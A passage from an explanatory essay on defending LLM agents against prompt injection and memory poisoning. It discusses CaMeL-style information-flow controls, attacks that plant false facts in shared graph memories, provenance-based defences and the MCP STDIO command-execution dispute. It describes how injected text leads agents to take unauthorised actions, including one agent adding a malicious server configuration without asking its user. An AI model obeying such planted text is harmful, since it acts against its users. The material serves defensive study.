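Second, an interpreter, an ordinary program with no AI, carries out the plan line by line. When it reaches the third line, it passes the note to the quarantined model. If the note contains an instruction to change the address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and cannot rewrite the plan, so it can only put a strange value into `damage`.

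Third, the interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their history. Here `address` comes from Lena's account, while `damage` comes from the courier's note and stays untrusted however many times the plan processes it.

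Fourth, before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason. A sensible policy for `book_shipment` would require the address to come from the customer's account. If someone had planned the task to take the address from the note instead, the interpreter would block the booking or require a person's approval.

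*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out the underlying guarantee formally: if data carries the label "untrusted", changing it cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. Write *t* for the trusted inputs and *u* and *u′* for any two versions of the untrusted ones. If a value *v* tests as trusted, then

v(t, u) = v(t, u′)

The address on the parcel is the same whatever the courier's note contains. A filter cannot support this kind of claim, because the claim covers every possible wording of the attack.

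The statement covers only values that someone decided to check. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. An injection cannot alter the subject or body, but it could alter the recipient without violating the policy. Willison describes a nearly identical task whose policy requires a trusted recipient. Both examples use the same mechanism, but their invariants differ because the policy writers chose to check different values.

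### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to Tallam and Miller, who cite an early figure from 2025. They attribute many of the failures to a strict default rule, which they say rejects any tool call with an argument that contains untrusted data, however harmless. In the shop, this rule would block the parcel because of the courier's comment, even though the address was safe.

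CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence. A filter that cleans up tool results needed about half the undefended agent's input tokens and 2.67 times its output tokens, and its security on the benchmark was similar to CaMeL's or better. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and CaMeL's advantage is against attacks outside that set.

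*ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL is significantly slower than lightweight defences, because each task may require writing a program, running it in the interpreter, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The two assessments are compatible, since the first is about speed and the second is mainly about how many tasks the agent can finish.

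Several attacks fall outside the guarantee altogether:

- **Hostile requests.** CaMeL trusts the user's message. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, unless the user pastes in text from a malicious website. It is a poor assumption for a shop, where the person typing may be an impostor. The shop would need to check who the customer is and restrict the session to that customer's data.
- **Text that a person reads.** If Lena asks for a summary of a document, a planted sentence can appear in the summary and mislead her. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning the agent's output, which brings back a filter.
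- **Indirect signals.** A plan can reveal a secret without ever sending it. If the number of times an agent repeats a harmless request depends on a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Errors and delays can leak information in the same way. Tallam and Miller recommend capping such repetitions and making successful and failed steps look alike from outside.
- **Bad policies.** Somebody has to write a rule for each tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules in organisations with hundreds of tools.

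Debenedetti and colleagues write, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is still not solved. They mention the work of maintaining policies and the risk that users will tire of approving requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Researchers have since extended CaMeL in several directions. Nikolaou and colleagues address the fact that CaMeL checks each tool call only when it happens. A plan may run for a long time before it reaches a forbidden step, and no policy can express a rule about the whole run, such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed". Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a map of all the paths it could take, and a standard verification program checks them before the agent calls any tool. A rule for payments reads

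AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state along every path", and a tainted value is one influenced by untrusted data. The rule is therefore that the agent must never send money if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. When a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model the offending path and prompts it for a better plan. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT treats each loop as if it might run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans. CaMeL's run-time checks still handle rules that depend on actual values, and the user's message is still trusted.

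*Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts CaMeL's approach to groups of agents, where an injection that one agent reads can spread to another in a message. *CapLite* is meant for agents built on small models and doesn't rely on the model to write security artifacts. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its labels. For example, an agent that takes an address from its memory can check where the address came from only if the memory recorded the source.

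### Removing the capability or changing the default

Removing a capability requires no policies or labels. If the shop's agent has no tool for booking shipments, no tracking note can make it book one. The guarantee covers only that tool, so an agent that can still email the warehouse may be able to get a parcel sent by asking. Customers also lose the feature, so suppliers often prefer to keep a risky capability and change whether it is on.

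Default settings matter because many people never change them. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail and calendar. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high under the default settings and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude reads the data silently. The cautious default made the flaw less severe for most users but did not remove it.

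A safer default also does not protect people who override it. Operators who switch off authentication on Mem0's server are as exposed as before, and so were users who turned on Langroid's unprotected mode. Sometimes the supplier leaves the choice to the user for each task. OpenAI recommends that people use Atlas without logging in to websites whenever a task does not require an account, which keeps private data out of the agent's reach for that task. This works well for comparing products, but not for tasks that require an account, such as returning a purchase.

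### Whether only redesign deserves the word "fix"

The argument for reserving the word "fix" for changes that rule an attack out draws on SQL injection. Developers fix a vulnerable database query by using parameterised queries, which make the attack impossible, and they don't count a filter that catches most attacks as a fix. Willison observes that if the defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into everything. Franzone applies the same standard to agents, saying that a supplier can patch an exploit but not the category. On this view, a supplier who blocks EchoLeak and announces a fix has stopped only the demonstrated attack, and the underlying flaw remains.

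OpenAI, by contrast, compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It therefore aims to reduce the risk over time by finding attacks early and responding fast. OpenAI describes this as a familiar lesson from security and calls the resulting updates "concrete fixes". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives organisations similar advice. Much of security does work this way. People accept spam filters and fraud checks that miss some cases, and they still use email although phishing remains unsolved.

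The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Companies can train people to recognise social engineering, but users cannot repair a model, so the comparison shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its customers. This is a fair point about responsibility, because some of OpenAI's advice, such as checking every confirmation carefully, asks users to make up for a weakness they did not create. But demanding a technical fix assumes that one is available, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a reliable guarantee unlikely with current models for an agent that can do anything in a browser. OpenAI could have offered a narrower agent, but it chose a riskier one.

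That defence is much weaker for the shop. Its agent performs a handful of tasks that the developers know in advance, and none of them requires a courier's note to choose an address. A design that prevents notes from doing so is available, though it would be slower and take more effort. If the shop installs a filter instead, it has decided that the redesign is not worth the delay and effort. That decision may be reasonable, but the shop cannot claim that nothing better was possible.

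The strict standard also has a problem. If "fix" means ending the whole class of attacks, even redesign does not qualify. CaMeL restores particular invariants under particular assumptions, and its creators say it does not solve prompt injection. It is easier to use the word "fix" accurately when saying what was fixed. Microsoft may well have fixed the route that EchoLeak used, and the shop could fix the flaw that lets untrusted text choose an address, but neither would have fixed prompt injection.

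| Remedy | What changes | What it guarantees | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the reported trigger | One input or route stops working | At most, that the demonstrated attack fails | Usually very little |
| Filters or model training | The system resists or catches more attacks | Nothing about any single attempt; success rates fall for attacks like those tested | Some harmless text or requests, which the filter blocks by mistake |
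| Limiting what a compromised agent can do | The agent has less data, fewer tools or fewer destinations, or needs approval | A ceiling on the harm, if the limits hold and the people approving pay attention | Some automation, and tasks that need wider access |
| Redesign that restores an invariant | Untrusted text can no longer influence specified decisions | The stated invariant, if the labels, policies and assumptions about trust are right | Speed, and tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads |
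| Removing the capability or changing the default | A tool, data source or setting disappears, or starts switched off | After removal, attacks that need it fail; a new default protects only those who keep it | The feature itself, or the convenience of having it on from the start |

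## Entity merging and retrieval ranking as a worked case

In an agent with long-term memory, a delivery address may go through several conversations, a summary and a merge before the agent uses it. Entity merging and retrieval ranking, two ordinary functions of that memory, make it easy to lose track of where the address came from. Developers can't simply remove these functions, because much of the memory's usefulness depends on them.

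### What merging and ranking take for granted

Suppose Lena has told the shop's agent to deliver to 14 Mill Lane. If the agent's memory merges that mention of her with those in an invoice and a courier's note, the agent can answer questions that no single record covers, such as whether the kettle on the invoice reached the address she gave. Mem0 promotes its graph for this benefit, saying that a question about Alice brings up facts from completely different memories. It also says developers don't have to define a schema first. Ranking is just as necessary, because only a few of Lena's records fit in the prompt.

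Merging relies on evidence about identity. *H-MEM* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that combines a tree of summaries with a graph. The software merges a mention into an existing entity if the cleaned-up names match exactly and the types are compatible. Like Neo4j's matching score, this rule tests whether two names refer to the same person and ignores who wrote the records. Suppose a stranger writes in a tracking note that L. Ortiz has moved to 9 Dock Road. The merge is correct because the note is about Lena, but it puts the stranger's statement beside her own. An agent that looks her up later finds two addresses that appear equally trustworthy, even though the merge checked only identity.

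Ranking makes a similar leap from relevance to reliability. H-MEM scores each item partly by how similar it is to the question and how well its date fits, and partly by a quantity called robustness:

R = exp(−(t − r) / (τ × (1 + η × ln(1 + n))))

Here *t* is the time of the question, *r* is when the system last consolidated the item into its longer-term summaries, and *n* is how many times it has done so. τ and η control how fast items fade and how much repetition slows the fading. With τ at 30 days and η at 1, an item last consolidated 30 days ago scores 0.55 if it has been consolidated once and 0.74 if nine times. Yu and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the item is "more likely to serve as reliable evidence". That is sensible when one honest person does all the writing, since people tend to repeat what is true and still matters. When strangers can write too, *n* can be the same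 whether nine mentions came from nine people or from one.

Both assumptions are part of the design, so neither weakness is a bug in the code.

### ShadowMerge

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) measured the extent of this weakness in a graph memory that several users share. The attacker has an ordinary user account and cannot see or edit the graph. The victim is another user who later asks a normal question. Mem0 stored a false fact about an entity alongside the true one and did nothing about the contradiction, so the model had to choose between them when it answered.

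The attack succeeded in 94.5% of cases on medical questions, 90.0% on online shopping and 97.0% on tasks that use tools, for an average of 93.8%. The best of the older attacks that Luo and colleagues adapted to the same conditions averaged 43.5%. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 97.3% under attack and 98.4% without it, so an operator who monitored only overall quality would have noticed little.

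Measurements inside the system show that the failure is in the memory. Mem0 stored the false fact and attached it to the intended entity in 95.8% of cases, and retrieved it for the victim's question in 94.8%, usually ranking it first. Changing the model that answers the question did not help. On a smaller sample, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time with GPT-5.5, 96.7% with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 95.3% with Gemini-3.1 Pro. Luo and colleagues also tried a sample of the tool tasks on Graphiti, the graph framework with the query bug described earlier, and the attack succeeded in 80% of them. That check was small, but it suggests the weakness is not limited to one product.

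The abstract says that "existing representative input-side defenses" are insufficient. The evidence is a test of one defence, in which a model rephrased the attacker's message before the memory stored it. The attack's average success rate was 91.3% both with and without rephrasing. With rephrasing, the rate fell from 90% to 80% on shopping and rose from 92% to 100% on the tool tasks. This result is not surprising, because rephrasing keeps the meaning of a message and the graph stores meaning. It is weak evidence about defences that check who is writing, and Luo and colleagues caution that their results "do not imply that all defenses fail".

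Luo and colleagues recommend that developers focus on the relations stored in memory instead of the wording. A memory could record the source of each relation, check whether the writer has authority over that kind of fact, resolve contradictions, limit which users see unresolved contradictions, and check for consistency on retrieval. They call these design directions and have not measured the delay, the false alarms or the effect on legitimate sharing.

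Luo and colleagues notified the vendors of the affected systems but report no reply. By then Mem0 had already redesigned its product. Version 2.0.0, released by mid-April 2026, removed the external graph store. Mem0's migration guide, *Open Source*, presents this as an improvement in accuracy and speed, not as a security fix. The current software no longer stores labelled relations, so the 93.8% figure does not apply to it. However, it still relies on ranking to choose between an old fact and a new one, with no separate step for resolving contradictions. In a general post on memory poisoning, Mem0 points out that each memory carries its source and time, and that developers can filter and rank by such details. Developers could use these details to build a defence, but someone would still have to write the policy for doing so.

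### Whether a graph's structure protects it

Graphs can be safer than flat records against some attacks. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack designed for flat retrieval on both a flat system and GraphRAG, a method that turns a collection of documents into a graph and answers questions from it. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 88.4% on the flat system to 57.6% on GraphRAG. On cybersecurity questions, it fell from 97.4% to 68.4%.

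Liang and colleagues give two explanations. The model that builds the graph reads false claims next to true ones and often drops or corrects the false ones. Retrieval also favours entities with many connections, and a newly planted entity has few. But the same structure makes other attacks more efficient. Many questions can depend on a single relation, so one false relation can spoil the answers to all of them. An attack designed for graphs succeeded up to 98% of the time.

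Most of the defences Liang and colleagues tried against that attack did little. Rephrasing the user's question lowered its success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Comparing the reasoning behind three separate answers prevented roughly 10% of attacks on two sets of questions and was ineffective on cybersecurity questions. A statistical test for machine-written text did barely better than chance at detecting text from GPT-4o. The one large improvement came from labelling each passage with a trust score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, which cut the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers knew in advance which passages were poisoned, and a shop would not.

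Graph databases offer another kind of protection by validating structure. They can require that an address belongs to a person and that every relation is of a type the schema allows. In *Structure Is Not Security*, the abstract of a talk for Neo4j's NODES conference on November 12, the independent security researcher Truta (2026) argues that such validation gives false assurance and that the database is the wrong place to look for a defence. Truta locates the problem in the extraction pipeline, which turns text into graph entries before they reach the database.

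The delivery address example supports this argument. "Lena Ortiz has delivery address 9 Dock Road" has the right types and an allowed relation, so it would pass every structural check. The GraphRAG results qualify the argument only slightly, since structure hindered attacks that ignored it and helped one that took it into account. Truta's point counts against checking only the form of a fact. A database could also check authority, as well as any other part of the system could, by storing who wrote each relation and refusing writers who lack authority.

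### Redesigning the memory around one address

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that only Lena can change where her parcels go. Several redesigns help provide this guarantee, and each restores a somewhat different invariant.

Giving each customer a separate memory keeps text from one customer out of another's conversation. ShadowMerge requires the attacker and the victim to share a memory, so this change would stop it between customers. Mem0 already lets developers restrict a search to one user's memories. The drawback is that the agent can't use what it learns from one customer to help another. If several neighbours report that the buzzer at 14 Mill Lane is broken, the agent can't use their reports when it arranges Lena's delivery. The shop could keep a shared store for such tips and exclude addresses from it. Separate memories also don't protect against a courier's note that enters Lena's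 own memory.

**Provenance on every relation.** If the memory records a source for every relation, the shop can trace each fact to whoever supplied it. This invariant provides accountability but doesn't stop attacks by itself. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that extracted relations from scientific documents and scored the graph against a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness. Linking each relation to its supporting passage and checking the support raised the score only from 0.106 to 0.107. Adding a model that could approve or reject relations raised it to 0.143, and using reviewers that specialised by subject and could also revise relations raised it to 0.156. The experiment tested extraction mistakes, not attacks, but the shop would also need some later step to act on the recorded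 source. Such steps require storage and extra model calls, and they delay new facts.

Provenance also has to cover merges and links. If an untrusted party links the records of two customers called L. Ortiz, the agent may retrieve the wrong customer's address. That address will still pass a check, because both addresses are genuine and properly sourced. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, produced this kind of error in a test ledger. Untrusted changes to a graph's structure misdirected 28 transfers over 499 actions, and a defence that checked the sources of the retrieved records permitted all 28.

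Their remedy is to answer the question twice. Write *G* for the whole graph and *G*ₐ for the graph without any link or merge that an untrusted party wrote. The system accepts an answer only if

answer(G) = answer(Gₐ)

This prevented all 28 transfers, blocked nothing legitimate and added 2–3% to the response time. Some memory systems don't need it, because the attack works only on rankings in which extra links can shift enough weight to change which facts are retrieved. One such ranking is Personalized PageRank, which spreads importance along the links of a graph. Graphiti's option to rank by graph distance was immune, although it relies even more heavily on the graph's structure. The attack also requires permission to write links directly, which another agent or a connected tool might have. On the main system that Fei and colleagues tested, an attacker who could only add text did not get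 the same hidden effect, because any text strong enough to change the result also appeared among the retrieved records.

**Explicit handling of conflicts.** Zep, the company behind Graphiti, tells customers in its guide *Mem0 Migration* that new data automatically invalidates old facts. This is convenient when Lena moves house. But Nguyen and colleagues warn against newest-wins rules, and such a rule is also a security risk because whoever wrote last controls Lena's address. A safer rule would keep both addresses, mark them as contradictory and book nothing until Lena chooses. The invariant is then that the agent never treats a disputed fact as settled until someone entitled to settle it has done so. Lena would have to answer more questions, even when she really has moved. Anyone who can write a contradictory note could also delay a parcel, so the rule would prevent some thefts but cause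 some late deliveries.

**Conservative or reversible merges.** A stricter matching threshold reduces false merges but leaves more of Lena's history split across nodes. It does not help with the note about Dock Road, where the match was right but the statement was false. With reversible merges, the memory keeps "Lena Ortiz" and "L. Ortiz" as separate nodes and joins them with a removable link, which the software follows when it answers a question. The shop can then always recover the records as they were before the merge, but the memory needs more storage and searches are slower.

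Trust labels complicate merging further. In Fei and colleagues' formal model, a merged entity takes the lowest trust level among its parts and the evidence for joining them. This rule is safe, but if the shop applied it to each customer as a whole, a single note from a courier would make everything about Lena untrusted, including the address she typed herself. Labelling each relation separately avoids this.

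**Source-aware ranking.** The shop could rank Lena's own statements above those of couriers. If source is only one factor in a score, this is a mitigation like the trust scores in GraphRAG, since a sufficiently relevant statement can still outrank one from a better source. If the software sorts by source first and relevance second, it restores the invariant that a less trusted statement never outranks a more trusted one. The agent will then sometimes rank stale information above current information, because a courier who reports that Mill Lane is closed today knows more about it than Lena does.

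### Authority bound to origin

Another approach is to let the agent remember almost anything but restrict which memories can justify an action. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes such a scheme. A monitor, which is an ordinary program outside the language model, enforces it in four steps:

1. When the memory stores an item, the monitor labels its origin as the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. It goes by the channel through which the item arrived and ignores the content.
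2. The origin determines what the item may do. Items from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform it, and outside items have no authority to act.
3. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted, however the agent rewords it.
4. Before a payment, shipment or similar action, the monitor checks the value that matters, such as the address. If an untrusted memory supplied it, the action needs support from at least two independent trusted sources, or the user's fresh approval of that exact action.

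Louck states the central property formally. Let D(x) be the authority of a stored item *x*, and let τ be any rewriting, echoing or repetition that an attacker can bring about without the consent of a trusted party. Then for every *x* and every τ,

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

Rewriting can lower an item's authority but never raise it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts much the same rule for summaries, which may keep information from a source but may not "upgrade the authority of the source".

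In the shop, the agent might read the note about Dock Road and write in its own words that Lena has moved. A month later, that sentence looks like something the agent learned from Lena. A filter that reads it will find nothing suspicious, but the monitor still has the original label and stops the agent from using the sentence to decide where a parcel goes.

Louck tested the scheme on eight models. With no defence, attacks succeeded 68% of the time when the text had lost the outward signs of its origin. Scoring memories by their content stopped every direct attack but left this rate unchanged. A defence that traced how each item was derived reduced it to 47%. With Louck's scheme, no attack succeeded, and every legitimate action that trusted sources supported still went through.

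A defence modelled on CaMeL also scored 68%, but Louck's version assumes that anything in long-term memory is clean, so it was bound to fail here. The result shows a gap in coverage between sessions and does not contradict CaMeL's guarantee within a single session.

Louck also tested the defence on Mem0. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without it and in none of 96 with it, and both versions allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions. Mem0 rewrites the text it stores, but the monitor kept its own record of origins, so the origin labels survived. Developers could add such a monitor to existing products without rebuilding the underlying memory.

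The scheme restores the invariant that untrusted text cannot authorise a consequential action unless trusted sources or the user back it, but it requires the user to confirm more actions. When Louck removed the option of using trusted sources to corroborate outside information, task completion fell from 96% to 77%. It is unclear how often two independent sources exist in practice. For a home address, the customer may be the only source, so Lena would have to approve nearly every address that came from elsewhere.

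The guarantee has other limits. It covers the agent's actions but not its answers, so the agent might still tell Lena that her parcel is going to Dock Road. It also depends on correct labels, and an impostor who logs in as Lena gets the label "user". When Louck simulated the compromise of two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Software checked the proof on a model with three memory slots and two sessions, and extending it to memories of any size relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

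Genuine messages can mislead as well. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), a check on origin alone accepts user messages even if someone has replayed or reordered them, or if some are missing. Suppose Lena writes "send it to my office" and then "no, send it home after all". If the agent shortens the conversation and loses the second message, the remaining instruction is hers but no longer what she wants. The proposed remedy is to authorise an action only on the user's complete messages in their original order.

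For a value as important as a delivery address, the shop could more simply always take it from Lena's account, as the CaMeL plan did, and let her change it only after logging in. The memory would still hold preferences and couriers' tips, with the merging and ranking that make them useful. Customers could no longer change an address by mentioning it in a chat, which seems a minor loss. But this option works only for the few facts that a shop can identify in advance as sensitive. An assistant that handles whatever its user brings up can't identify them in advance, so it needs something closer to Louck's scheme.

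### Old data after new code

None of these changes affects what is already in the memory. Installing the repaired version of curl removed the faulty check, but installing a better memory system doesn't remove the false address from the shop's memory. Mem0 tells users who upgrade that they don't need to migrate any data, so a false statement among the stored memories survives the upgrade. Louck's monitor assigns labels when items arrive, so older items have none. The shop would have to trust all its old memories, including any planted ones, or distrust them all and ask every customer to confirm everything again.

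Deleting the false item is hard because nobody can reliably undo an ordinary merge unless the software recorded which links came from which mention. Summaries are even harder to correct. If a model has condensed forty messages into a paragraph, deleting one message doesn't remove its influence on the paragraph, and deleting the paragraph also loses what the other thirty-nine contributed.

Good provenance records solve part of this. According to Zep's migration documentation, deleting an episode (one message or record that the system took in) also deletes data derived only from that episode, while facts with another source remain. Keeping those facts is right if the other source is independent, but if it is the agent's own reply repeating the false address, the false address remains after the original episode is deleted.

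In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents clean up after an attack. Their benchmark has 310 cases drawn from office work, daily life, and coding and science. In one example, an agent reads a payment instruction that is valid only until June 30 and stores it without the date, which turns a temporary arrangement into a standing rule. In July the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

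Each case has three stages. The agent first meets harmful content during an ordinary task and may store it. The experimenters then make two copies of the memory. They give the agent a normal task with one copy, to see whether the stored content causes harm, and use the other to test whether the agent can repair its memory. The repair request is neutral and does not identify the bad entry. Chen and colleagues ran all the cases on 24 combinations of language model, agent program and memory system.

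On average, the harmful content persisted in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the harmful content and kept every legitimate memory the case required. Agents achieved this in 56.1% of the successfully poisoned cases. They removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% but kept all the required memories in only 62.5%, so most failures involved losing required memories. A shop that checked only whether the Dock Road entry had gone would count many of these failures as repairs, even if the agent had also deleted Lena's real address.

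Results varied widely around the averages. A-MEM, a system that stores memories as linked notes, produced both the best and the worst results, 93.3% with one combination of agent program and model and 21.2% with another. Mem0 averaged about 57% without entity links and 51% with them, so there is no sign that linking memories by entity makes them easier to clean. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and a model judged most of the outcomes, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences mean little. The neutral request also makes the task harder than it would be for an operator who already knew which entry was false.

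Rebuilding an agent's memory from the original records may be the most dependable way to clean it. Zep advises customers moving from Mem0 to feed in their original messages and records, so that the software builds a new graph, rather than convert stored memories one by one. A shop could do the same after an attack, leaving out the couriers' notes or labelling them as untrusted. This works only if the shop kept the original messages after the agent summarised them, which means holding more of its customers' personal data for longer.

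## Who must act when the supplier says the behaviour is intended

The shop can redesign a memory it runs itself, but it has much less control over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it and many other developers use to connect agents to outside tools. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a weakness in one part of MCP. Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that this part was working as expected. The two companies disagreed about who should change the software, although they agreed on what it did.

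### What the local transport does

An MCP client can reach a remote server, such as the delivery company's, over the web. It reaches a local server through STDIO, short for standard input and output, the channels that programs on one computer use to pass text to each other. Suppose the shop's local server is a program on its warehouse computer that prints parcel labels. A developer saves the command for starting this program in a configuration file. When the agent needs a label, the client runs the command and exchanges messages with the program.

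Cantina, another security company, traced these steps through MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build MCP into their products. The SDKs start whatever program the command in the configuration names, with the privileges of the person running the client, and don't first check that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run, as VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains.

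This is harmless while the shop's own developer writes the command. But some products have a web page for adding MCP servers, and anyone who can use the page can enter a command. In others, the model can edit the configuration file, so text planted on a website may lead the model to add a command. Cantina describes three parts of an attack: software that launches the command it receives, a way for untrusted input to reach that command, and a client with enough privileges to do damage. The SDK supplies the first, and the product built on it usually supplies the other two.

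### What OX documented and what it estimated

OX Security started its research in November 2025, contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and published on April 15, after more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. The flaws in those projects are the best-documented part of its work. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve products, each with its own CVE number because its developers can fix it without waiting for the others.

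The developers responded in different ways. LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7. Upsonic, an agent framework, has included a warning since version 0.72.0. In Windsurf, a code editor, hostile web content could add and start a malicious server without a click from the user, and VentureBeat found no confirmed fix as of May 1. OX also ran commands on six live services with paying customers. Nine of the 11 MCP server directories it tried accepted a harmless test entry.

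The larger figures are weaker evidence. OX's headline refers to "up to 200K servers", but VentureBeat reports that OX extrapolated from about 7,000 servers it found on public internet addresses with STDIO active. Neither number measures how many servers would let an outsider choose the command, which depends on the product and its settings. OX also cites 150 million downloads, but one developer's automated systems may download the same library hundreds of times.

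OX also has a commercial interest. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads* describes new features in the company's own products that detect this pattern. That is a reason to be careful with the estimates, but it doesn't undermine the CVEs. Several suppliers have shipped fixes, and OX's advisory lists five similar flaws that other researchers reported separately. The MCP maintainers don't dispute the mechanism either. Cantina quotes their meeting notes of March 31, 2026, which equate STDIO with "arbitrary local binary execution".

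Anthropic's position is known mostly from second-hand reports. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival security tool, quotes the company as telling OX that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat attributes only the word "expected" explicitly to Anthropic and the rest to OX. It had no reply from Anthropic and found no separate public statement. Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated its security guidance to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution, but the researchers said this "didn't fix anything".

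### The argument for changing the SDKs

One change to the SDKs would reach every product that uses them, once its developers installed the update. Otherwise, thousands of developers would each have to write the same check correctly, and OX's list of CVEs suggests that many won't. In an interview with VentureBeat, machine-learning executive Carter Rees argued that a failure repeated across so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake.

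A later case supports the point about developers. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that each repaired the same weakness in their own MCP servers. That weakness, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses it shouldn't contact, is different from the one discussed here. Still, if Google and JPMorgan can both make a known mistake, smaller teams will make it too.

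According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four remedies:

- The SDKs would start only programs declared in a manifest, instead of running any command.
- The SDKs would block high-risk programs by default and allow only commands on a list.
- Developers would have to turn on a mode marked as dangerous before a product could build a command from changing input.
- Directories would require each server to carry a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

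Flowise, a tool for building agents, had already tried something like the second remedy. It allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but OX bypassed the restriction because some permitted programs can start others. The flyingpenguin post takes this as proof that developers can't solve the problem on their own. The bypass is equally good evidence against OX's proposed list, which would have the same gap in the SDK unless it excluded programs that many legitimate servers need.

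A manifest helps only if outsiders can't write it. The dangerous mode looks more useful, because a developer who hadn't realised that a settings page could launch programs would find out when the SDK blocked it. But it would do little for products that exist to let users add any server, since their developers would turn the mode on.

### The argument for leaving them alone

The opposing case starts from STDIO's purpose, which is to launch a local program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and adds that the transport "is not a sandbox". VentureBeat reconstructs the rest of the argument. Whoever can write the configuration is already entitled to run programs on that machine, so the SDK gives them no new power. If the SDK restricted the command, an attacker could put the harmful code inside a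 permitted server. A universal standard also can't anticipate every program someone may have good reason to run.

Many other suppliers gave OX similar answers. The advisory lists rejected reports involving LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon, NVIDIA and several coding assistants. NVIDIA's rejection fits poorly with its argument that CVEs belong in frameworks and applications instead of models, because the report concerned its own agent framework. The suppliers' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since the answer saves each of them work.

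The argument holds if only authorised people control the configuration. That is true of the label printer but was false for Windsurf, where the model changed the configuration after reading a hostile page. Developers of older software could reasonably assume that only a person would change a configuration file. But people now use agents to edit files, often just after the agents have read text from strangers.

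However, the SDK can't repair the premise by inspecting commands, because it receives text with no record of who wrote it. The same command may be legitimate from the shop's developer and an attack from a visitor. Only a component that can identify where text came from can enforce the invariant that untrusted text cannot determine which program runs, and that component is usually in the product.

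Cantina recommends a design that would do this. The product keeps a catalogue of approved servers, the user picks one by name, and the product looks up the command itself. This redesign restores the invariant within one product, provided that outsiders can't edit the catalogue. OX's dangerous mode would change the default, which would prompt more developers to adopt such a design. Anthropic therefore has a good case for refusing to sanitise commands in the SDK, but a poor one for calling the present behaviour a secure default.

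### Dividing the work

The protocol's owners set its default behaviour, so they are responsible for it. Developers know where a command came from and can keep outsiders away from it. The shop, as the deployer, decides whether a settings page is reachable from the internet and what the agent's computer can access, and it can run the software in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data from an intruder, but notes that the intruder could still steal computing power or use the service to disguise other traffic.

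These duties depend on one another. The shop can't isolate a risky component if it doesn't know that the component launches programs. A developer may not know either if the SDK's default gives no sign of it.

Suppliers of coding assistants often leave the final approval to the user. OX found that a prompt injection could make Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot change their MCP configuration, but only after the user clicked to allow it. Under those suppliers' standards, this wasn't a vulnerability because the user had approved the change, even if the user didn't know what the new configuration would do. Windsurf made the change without asking, and it was the only one of these assistants to receive a CVE from this research.

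### Who governs MCP now

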